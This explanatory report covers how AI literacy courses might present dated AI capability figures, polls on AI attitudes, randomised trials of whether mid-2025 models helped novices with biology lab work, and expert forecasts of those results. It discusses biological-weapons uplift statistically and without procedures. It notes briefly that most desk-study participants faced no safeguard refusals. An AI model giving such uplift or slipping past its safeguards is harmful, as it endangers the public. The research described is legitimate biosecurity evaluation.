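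The material on weapons could be brief. It would compare what models can now do with the obstacles an attacker still faces, report how beginners performed in laboratory trials, and name the model they used.

### Why each claim needs a name and a date

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the test could no longer distinguish between the best models. Epoch had revised the tier since launch, so the two scores are not from exactly the same test, but a revision can hardly explain a rise of more than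 90 points.

In July 2025, AI failed about 19 in 20 of these problems. Fourteen months later, the best model failed about 1 in 40. S. 1699 would have the Commerce Department update its material every year, as needed. If the government had published an annual edition of its course in July 2025, people could have kept reading the old figure while most of this improvement took place, and those who believed it would have badly underestimated AI.

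The Labor Department's framework has a better answer to this problem. It warns against treating AI literacy as a fixed curriculum, since new capabilities appear every few months, and recommends building courses from units that instructors can swap. An instructor could keep the lasting lessons in a separate unit from figures that need regular updates. It will probably still be true in 2028 that a fluent answer can be false, that a benchmark score measures a model and not its user, and that a claim of uplift depends on the comparison group. The guessing rates will be out of date long before then, so they could go on a single dated page that somebody checks every month or two.

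People need a date to tell whether a figure is still true, and a model's name to tell whether it was ever true of the model they use. In the autumn 2026 results, the highest guessing rate is almost fifteen times the lowest, so "AI guesses about half the time when it doesn't know" describes Claude Opus 5.5 well and Gemini 4 Argon very badly. The effort setting matters too, because a company may give its free users a quicker and cheaper setting than the one the testers chose. A complete claim would name the test, the model, the setting and the month. The sentence would be clumsy, but people would know what to check before repeating it.

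Naming models creates a difficulty for courses with commercial sponsors. Amii's *Five AI Learning Resources Now in Development* reports that Google supports Amii's workforce readiness programme, and the student course uses that programme's network of colleges. A table of guessing rates would make Google's models look good, and a sceptical student could fairly ask who was paying. The sponsorship doesn't show that Google has influenced any lesson. An instructor could answer the question by disclosing the funding beside the table and linking to the original results.

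### What the public believes

Differently worded polls find that Americans are worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, from October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* compared five surveys and found this in all of them. It also cited a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

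Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. According to the Government of Canada's strategy, half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity, 34% think it is good for society, and 36% think it is harmful.

These polls measure what voters feel, which is useful for politicians to know, but they don't measure whether voters are well informed. Whether AI is developing "too fast" depends partly on a person's values, so answers can't be marked right or wrong. The question about human survival measures how concerned people are, and specialists disagree about how concerned anyone should be. None of the questions mentions biological or chemical weapons, so course designers couldn't use the results to learn what people believe about them.

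Questions about knowledge can also mislead if people grade themselves. Canada's strategy reports that fewer than four in ten Canadians say they have moderate or high knowledge of AI. This measures confidence, which a good course might lower at first as people discover how much they had misunderstood. The strategy also cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy and 42nd for trust in AI. Two low rankings for one country can't show that training creates trust, and people who already like AI may be more willing to take a course on it.

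Pollsters could instead test knowledge directly, for example by asking whether a company can withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. The answers would help course planners decide which mistakes to correct. If pollsters asked about worry in the same survey, they could also find out whether the best informed people are more or less worried than everyone else.

### Evidence that courses improve understanding

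There is very little evidence that courses like these make people's views more accurate. The S. 1699 campaign has not started, Article 4 requires no particular result, and the Labor Department advises training providers to check whether participants are gaining skills but sets no common test. In Canada, Amii presented figures at the launch on its reach to date, including 1.3 million learners worldwide, more than 184,000 school learning kits and more than 6,600 teachers trained. These figures show that Amii can run a large programme, but they don't measure what people learned.

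Amii gave the colleges in its network access to the student course in December 2025, and they ran pilots of various sizes. Amii then gathered feedback through a survey and used it to make the course work better with the colleges' different online learning systems. This was useful, but it didn't test students' understanding before and after the course.

Such a test would be cheap. Amii could give every student the same short quiz, with a randomly chosen half taking it before the course and the other half afterwards. About 1,600 students in each half, a tiny fraction of the million Canada hopes to reach, would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who answer a question correctly. The main risk is that struggling students might drop out before the later quiz and make the course look better than it is, so Amii would have to count the dropouts. It could repeat the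 quiz six months later to see how much people remembered, though some of the correct answers might have changed by then.

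## Laboratory trials of whether AI helps beginners do biology

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, the experts were answering questions in their own specialties. Reports on AI and biological risk often cite this result, so a course on the subject would have to explain it.

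The 94% figure is the share of experts that the model beat, though people could easily mistake it for the model's own score. The experts scored low, averaging about 22% according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones.

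The test also leaves out part of the work, because someone who knows the field has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms. A beginner with a failed experiment would have to do that alone, then judge whether the model's advice was any good and carry it out by hand.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested how much AI helped beginners with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial, the largest of its kind to be made public. The 153 participants were adults from the Boston area with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, so these novices probably knew more biology than most people.

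An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The two groups worked in separate spaces for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines, for the internet-only group. Four members of that group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusions.

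Using low-risk materials, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

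The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so safeguards are unlikely to explain a poor result. The Frontier Model Forum announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was funding the study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. The AI companies behind the Forum benefit from reassuring results, but Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main measure before the participants started work, which made it hard to switch later to one that gave a more reassuring result.

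### Four people against five

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people who had only the internet did so (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%). Hong and colleagues reported no statistically significant difference, meaning that chance alone could easily produce a gap this large.

News reports could turn that into "AI doesn't help", which goes well beyond the evidence. If one more person with AI had finished, the groups would have been level. If two more had finished, the AI group would have been ahead. A rough confidence interval shows how much uncertainty such small numbers leave:

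- The difference is 5.2% − 6.6%, or about −1.4 percentage points.
- Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial, is √(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76), or about 3.8 points.
- The 95% interval is −1.4 ± (1.96 × 3.8), which runs from about −9 to +6 points.

This formula is crude when so few people succeed, but a method better suited to small counts gives a similar range, from about −10 to +7 points. AI could therefore have confused beginners so that fewer of them finished, or it could have raised the share who finished by six points, nearly doubling it.

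Hong and colleagues also calculated the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. If AI doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement. Almost two in three such trials would therefore report "no significant difference" even though AI helped. An 80% chance of detecting the improvement would require roughly 400 people in each group.

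The trial was this weak because the tasks were much harder than its designers and outside forecasters had expected. The designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. An advantage of more than 20 percentage points is far outside the interval, so the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not greatly improve beginners' chances of finishing, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

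### Progress on the way to failure

The groups' results on the separate tasks look better for AI. Active Site published these completion rates in its own summary:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
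| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The largest gap was in growing human cells, where 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Even the gap in the number who succeeded just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It reached that threshold among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but with so many comparisons in one study, one could easily do so by chance.

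Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed 21 of them, all except the final step of assembling DNA. The steps are not independent, so this result is weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 coin tosses, which would almost never happen by chance. Anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones, so a few capable people in one group could put it ahead on a whole series of steps.

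Hong and colleagues made a more cautious estimate using a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helped at all at roughly 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is a reason to run another trial rather than a confirmed finding.

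Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI came to think it was helping less. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because a video shows what a healthy dish of cells looks like and how to hold the equipment. People who used AI more were not measurably more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work.

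### Beginners at a desk

Zhang and colleagues published a much more striking result the same month. They gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with either the internet alone or the internet plus several AI models. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, switching between the two conditions. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks, usually one each.

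After statistical adjustment, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper's summary describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones). The effect is still large, and the statistical evidence for it is far stronger than for anything in the laboratory trial.

Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged about 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts averaged 22%. The comparison favours the novices, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while Zhang and colleagues gave novices ample time. A teacher could fairly tell a class that beginners with AI and plenty of time can outscore experts who have little time, but not that AI turns beginners into experts.

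The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. Some novices presumably rejected good advice or asked the wrong questions. AI improved novices' calibration, but they were still badly overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% of the time without it.

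AI made no clear difference on one long task, for which Zhang and colleagues had given participants the main scientific paper they needed. The internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Much of AI's value in desk-based work may therefore come from finding the right information, but this result is hard to interpret because the task was missing an instruction and the models sometimes refused to help.

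In the same study, nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards. Some may have had trouble without mentioning it, and the tests included questions with ordinary scientific uses, which a model has little reason to refuse. Even so, a course shouldn't tell people that chatbots reliably refuse to discuss dangerous biology.

### Why desk and bench can disagree

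A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, falls between the two larger studies. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the organisers' observations are more useful than the success rates.

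An early version of the chatbot, for example, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. An experienced scientist would have ignored the instruction, but a beginner may search for the button or wonder whether they have the wrong machine. The later version used in the pilot mostly avoided such mistakes, but some volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down.

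Written tests avoid most of these difficulties. A test question is complete and clearly worded, and its answer can be marked at once. In a laboratory, a mistake may not show for days, and a beginner may not know which of a dozen actions caused it. A model can only respond to what the beginner tells it. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more from the same model because they can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next.

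Records from the Active Site trial cast doubt on the view, held by many people, that its result proves tacit knowledge protects the public. Their reasoning is that a chatbot can't supply hands-on skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on a planning step in the DNA task that people can do entirely on a computer.

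The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, and most of the others seemed to have failed at the practical work. But many had requested several materials at once and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and the 12 who succeeded make up 41% of that group.

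Poor planning, often based on wrong advice from the models, therefore explains some of the failures that looked like poor lab technique, but not all, since more than half of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Those 29 may also have been more careful than the others, so better advice might not have raised everyone's success rate to 41%. But bad advice is a much shorter-lived obstacle than lack of practice, because developers can improve a model for everyone at once. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better.

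### The evidence on newer models

The models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old, and no comparable public trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December. METR had recommended running one about every six months. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year, and companies usually release a model within a few weeks of finishing it. METR thinks the main shortage is of people who can organise such trials.

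The newer evidence therefore comes mostly from benchmarks and companies' judgments of their own models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built the test because everyday laboratory work involves many failed experiments and ambiguous images, while older tests rely on tidy charts chosen for publication.

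The best models still have difficulty choosing the next experiment in a laboratory project. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real projects up to a point where the scientists had to make that choice. The two best agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The test has only 20 tasks, and it marks agents against what one laboratory decided, even if another choice would have been reasonable. Agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments and often improved after a one-sentence hint, which a trained scientist could supply but a beginner probably couldn't.

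Anthropic publishes assessments of the chemical and biological risks of its Claude models. It distinguishes between models that could help people with basic technical training make a known weapon and models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 in the lower category but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Around September, Anthropic reached the same overall judgment about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

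Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* stated that Claude Fable 5, the version the company sells more widely, could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities that they "could not find anywhere else". In the same period, Anthropic judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

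These judgments deserve weight because Anthropic can test its models without safeguards and outsiders usually can't. But its interests are mixed, since admitting a danger could invite regulation, while describing a model as alarmingly capable can also advertise it. More importantly, although the statements are good evidence that the 2025 trial is out of date, they can't replace its measurements, because "could meaningfully help" doesn't specify how many more beginners would finish a task.

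### Beginners or trained people

Some critics think trials of beginners address the wrong danger. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI's help to experts matters more for the most serious risks and will arrive first. An expert already has the practical skill that beginners lack, and may need AI only for one difficult step. On this view, a trial that shows little help to beginners could reassure people while AI is already helping the more dangerous users.

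One reply is that beginners far outnumber experts. Suppose 1,000 beginners and ten experts want to cause harm, and AI raises each beginner's chance of success from zero to 0.1% and each expert's from 10% to 20%. AI would then add one expected success in each group (1,000 × 0.001 and 10 × 0.1). These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that the answer depends on how many beginners and experts want to cause harm, which no laboratory trial can measure. Experts might also attempt something worse, such as a new weapon rather than a known one.

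A more practical reason to test beginners is that researchers know how to run those trials. METR agrees that studies of expert teams are essential, but expects them to be much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, original research has no agreed standard of success, and the work itself could produce dangerous knowledge. Beginners' results are useful in the meantime. METR says the Active Site trial led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat, and it showed how rarely beginners succeed without AI, which specialists had disputed.

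The known attempts at misuse give the critics some support. In September 2026, Anthropic reported blocking five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The company could not always tell whether the work was meant for weapons or medicine. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the help limited, partly because its filters had kept the researcher from using its stronger models.

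The five cases, all at one company, show that a course shouldn't describe the typical misuser as an ignorant loner. They can't show whether scientists or beginners pose the greater threat, partly because scientists who spend weeks on a project leave more for investigators to find than beginners who give up after an hour.

Participants in the Active Site trial used Claude Opus 4. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic also said that older models such as Opus 4 could not meaningfully help even a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that this was no longer true of its newer models.

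AI agents could also narrow the gap between beginners and experts by operating specialist software for beginners. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents running on seven models could choose and start biological design tools. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performed a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could run two of the tools on simple test tasks, though most did so inconsistently. Closed models often refused tasks that looked risky, in contrast to the experience of most participants in the desk study.

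Lee and colleagues also varied how much biological detail they gave the agents. More detail helped only sometimes. This is a modest point against the critics' argument, since it means an expert's knowledge does not always improve an agent's results.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear evidence

All the trials so far concern biology, and there is much less public evidence on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Amazon study described earlier covered all four kinds of weapon, but it used only written plans and confirmed material uplift only for radiological threats.

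The nearest public evidence on chemical weapons often comes from assessments that also cover biological weapons. Anthropic, for example, assesses both risks under one label, so people who read only its overall conclusion can't tell how much of it rests on chemistry. Active Site has named chemical synthesis as a skill that a future trial could measure. Such a trial should be feasible, since beginners could try to make a harmless compound that is similarly difficult to produce. But it would not test whether they could get controlled ingredients, just as the biology trial supplied its participants with everything they needed.

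A similar trial for nuclear weapons is harder to imagine, because no one would give volunteers weapons-grade material. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that organisms, unlike that material, occur in nature and multiply with ordinary laboratory equipment. Excellent advice from an AI model might therefore help a small group seeking a nuclear weapon less than it would help one working in biology. The Amazon result suggests that AI can improve a beginner's plan for a radiological attack, but the beginner would still need to obtain the radioactive source.

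METR notes that models' scores in different scientific fields tend to rise together, which is a reason to expect a model that is good at virology questions to be good at chemistry questions too. Its effect on what people can do may still differ between the two fields, because the obstacles outside the model are so different. The scarcity of public evidence is not a reason for reassurance or alarm, since it mostly reflects what researchers can study safely and publish.

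### What a non-specialist can safely say

The statements below are accurate as of early December 2026. The confidence levels are judgments based on the evidence above, and the last column gives the kind of news that should make people reconsider.

| Statement | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps beginners answer hard written questions about biology. | High | Several larger studies that found no benefit |
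| With mid-2025 AI, most beginners still could not complete a demanding series of laboratory tasks in eight weeks. | High | Nothing about 2025, but a trial of newer models could make it irrelevant |
| Mid-2025 AI did not raise beginners' completion of those tasks by 20 percentage points or more. | High | A larger trial of the same models with a very different result |
| Mid-2025 AI gave beginners some help with individual laboratory steps. | Moderate | A larger trial that found no such help |
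| The best 2026 models would help beginners in a laboratory more than the 2025 models did. | Moderate | A trial of 2026 models, in either direction |
| Without safeguards, the best 2026 models could give real help to some people trying to make a biological weapon. | Moderate, because it relies mainly on a developer's own tests | Independent tests of the same models |
| AI adds more to the danger from trained people than to the danger from beginners. | Low | Laboratory trials with experts, and better knowledge of who intends harm |
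| AI gives little help with chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. | Too little public evidence to say | Published trials, or declassified findings, for each kind of weapon |

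## How experts changed their minds when the trial results came in

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran for Active Site. Before Active Site had the results of its laboratory trial, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists tried to predict them. Three months later, 65 of these 77 people learned the results and answered again. Policymakers who hear about a surprising study are in a similar position, but few of them write down their expectations beforehand.

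### The forecasts and the results

The main question was what share of beginners in each group would complete all three core tasks. The table gives the median (middle) forecast from each group of respondents.

| | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Across the whole sample, the medians implied that AI would more than double the completion rate, but the trial found no clear difference. Active Site's planning assumptions were further from the trial's results than the survey's overall medians were.

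The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated how well beginners would do without AI. They expected 30% of people to finish without it, more than four times the true figure, and thought AI would raise that rate by only a third. The superforecasters expected AI to double the rate. Experienced laboratory workers may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn, but the survey did not test this.

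Hong and colleagues, who designed the trial, also made the opposite mistake. They expected beginners to find growing human cells difficult, because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it. So the experts could not reliably predict from experience which tasks beginners would find hard.

The groups of respondents were small, and none of the tested differences between them was statistically significant. Parry and colleagues also resampled the answers repeatedly to see whether the groups kept the same order.

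In more than 75% of the new samples, the superforecasters again had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest. Parry and colleagues consider this order robust, but it could differ in up to a quarter of samples. The safer conclusion is only that the virologists' expertise gave them no visible advantage.

### Why a large surprise moved the risk estimate so little

The survey also asked about the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, defined as one that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered twice, 26 lowered their estimate after learning the results, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

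The risk estimate fell by a third, although the median forecast for the AI group had been about five times too high. The smaller revision may be reasonable, because the outbreak question covered much more than the trial did. It included accidental leaks from laboratories as well as deliberate releases, and trained scientists could cause either. The trial tested only beginners and supplied them with everything they needed.

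The question was also about 2028, while the trial used models from mid-2025. Respondents still expected AI to become more useful in the laboratory. After seeing the results, their median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

Respondents cut their estimates of beginners' ability to produce a virus from start to finish by much more than they cut their estimates of outbreak risk. They seem to have concluded that beginners were less capable than they had thought, but that most of the outbreak risk came from other sources.

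Opinions also moved closer together. At first, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference, but the range was notably narrower in the follow-up. However, respondents had by then seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, and some may have moved towards the others' forecasts. The survey had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing the results, so it can't show how much of any change the trial caused. An organiser who finds that people agree more after a briefing should be equally careful, because a group can converge on a wrong answer.

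The 15 people who had predicted the trial results most accurately were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median outbreak estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. That is somewhat lower than everyone else's, but the difference is small compared with the range of estimates in the whole sample.

### What a fivefold effect would mean

Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that a trial in 2026 found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of beginners finishing with AI and 5% without. The median outbreak estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. In a scenario where half of the beginners with AI finished, the median was 1.3%.

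A simple model gives almost the same numbers. In it, 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3% come from laboratory accidents, trained scientists and other sources unrelated to beginners, and the remaining 0.1 points rise in proportion to beginners' success. A fivefold increase in that success gives 0.2 + (5 × 0.1), or 0.7%, and a tenfold increase gives 1.2%. Respondents may not have reasoned this way, but their answers fit the view that beginners accounted for about a third of the original risk. A newspaper that reported "fivefold uplift" as "five times the risk" would therefore badly misrepresent their answers.

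There is some reason to doubt their answers about imagined results. Before the real results came in, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to finish and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. Yet an imagined result of 25%, slightly below that expectation, produced an estimate of 0.7%. One reason could be that only 5% finished without AI in the imagined trial, so AI accounted for more of the success. People may also react more strongly to a result when a question states it explicitly.

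An earlier survey raises the same doubt. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most respondents thought that would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it within months of the survey. The later survey's median was still 0.3%.

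The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different samples and slightly different questions. The later respondents may also have had good reason to think a high test score mattered less than the earlier experts had supposed. Still, a teacher who tells a class that the risk will be five times higher once AI passes some test should add that experts have made this kind of prediction before, and that the median estimate did not rise when AI passed the test.

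The surveys also showed that experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, then overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Students who heard only about the first mistake would probably become too alarmed, and those who heard only about the second too complacent.

### Choosing teachers

The survey suggests that virologists and biosecurity experts may be no better than others at predicting what beginners will manage to do. Organisers who want someone to explain AI and biological risk will naturally look to these experts, who can still explain what laboratory work involves and correct factual mistakes.

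*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of the treatments, although their forecasts were still informative. Expertise in a field did not make people more accurate, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. These were social science projects, so the findings may not apply fully to biology. Even so, a confident speaker makes a strong impression in a 45-minute briefing, and organisers should not treat that confidence as a sign of accuracy.

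Replacing the virologists with superforecasters would be just as wrong. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions whose answers later became known, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

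Superforecasters were worse than experts at predicting AI progress. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. A tendency to expect little from AI may have hurt their forecasts of AI progress and helped their forecasts of the laboratory trial.

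In the tournament, the group's median forecasts were considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, so a teacher who needs to give a probability should show the median and range from a mixed group as well as any personal estimate. People's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no relation to their views about catastrophes later this century, so a speaker's good record on short-term questions is worth knowing but does not settle who is right about the largest risks.

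### How to score a probability

Organisers could ask possible teachers and audience members for forecasts, stated as probabilities, and grade the forecasts once the answers are known. A formula for doing this is called a scoring rule. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

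Someone who says a statement is 80% likely to be true scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if it is true and (0 − 0.8)², or 0.64, if it is false. Lower scores are better. Researchers average the scores over many questions, because one bad score may be bad luck. A person who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, a useful benchmark.

Some researchers add the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "true" and "false", which doubles every score. In an example from *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a 75% forecast that comes true scores 0.125 on this scale instead of 0.0625. Scores from two studies can be compared directly only if both used the same version.

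Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, which is the lowest, by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes a statement is 70% likely to be true can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, if they say 70%. They can expect 0.30 if they say 100% and 0.25 if they say 50%. In general, a person who believes *p* but says *q* can expect a score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on *q*, and the first is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

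Security officials do badly by this measure. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who judged how likely statements about international affairs were to be true. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true less than 60% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question. They gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. These were quick answers to a survey, and officials may be more careful when they have time and a real decision to make.

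The Brier score is almost useless for the outbreak estimates. If 2028 passes without a major outbreak, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 0.2% scores 0.000004. It would take many centuries of outcomes to show which forecast was closer to the truth. A test of a briefing therefore needs questions about more common events, such as trial results or the scores of new models.

### A briefing that raises everyone's estimate

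In an invented example, forty staff members estimate the chances of ten developments in AI and biology over the next six months, and four of the ten eventually happen. For simplicity, each person gives all ten the same probability. Half begin at 10% and half at 50%. A vivid briefing then raises everyone's estimate by 20 percentage points.

| | Estimate before | Brier score before | Estimate after | Brier score after |
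|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began too low | 10% | 0.33 | 30% | 0.25 |
| Began too high | 50% | 0.25 | 70% | 0.33 |
| Average | 30% | 0.29 | 50% | 0.29 |

Someone who said 10% scores 0.81 on each of the four developments that happened and 0.01 on each of the six that didn't, for an average of 0.33. After the briefing, the same person says 30% and scores 0.49 on each of the four and 0.09 on each of the six, which improves the average to 0.25. Everyone is more worried after the briefing, but the group's average score doesn't change because the people who began at 50% get worse by the same amount.

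This briefing helped half of the staff and harmed the other half, so the average Brier score showed no effect. For a similar reason, *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) recommends measuring people's beliefs before giving them information. When some people's initial estimates are too high and others' are too low, accurate information should move them in opposite directions, and the average can hide both changes.

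If a briefing led everyone to say 40%, the whole group would score 0.24. To do better, people would have to learn which developments were more likely than others. For example, they might learn to expect new models to do well on written tests, but to be more doubtful about predictions of success in the laboratory.

### A fair test of a briefing

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports a randomized test of a briefing that took about two minutes to read. Some officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all would have scored better if they had been less certain. These officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not read the briefing (lower is better).

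This is an impressive improvement for a two-minute briefing, but the briefed officials still did worse than someone who always said 50%. About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution rather than a better ability to tell true statements from false ones. The article advises readers to treat things they think unlikely as closer to 40% than 10%. That suits the statements in the survey, since those rated at 10% were true 32% of the time, but it would be far too high for the yearly risk of a major outbreak. The officials could be tested only once, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasted.

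An agency could test a briefing on AI and CBRN risks in the same way. Suppose it plans to brief several hundred legislative staff. It would first ask all of them for probabilities on a set of questions, then randomly choose half to attend the briefing. The others would attend an equally long session on another subject and get the AI briefing after the test. Researchers have run randomised experiments on legislators themselves, so the approach is feasible in politics.

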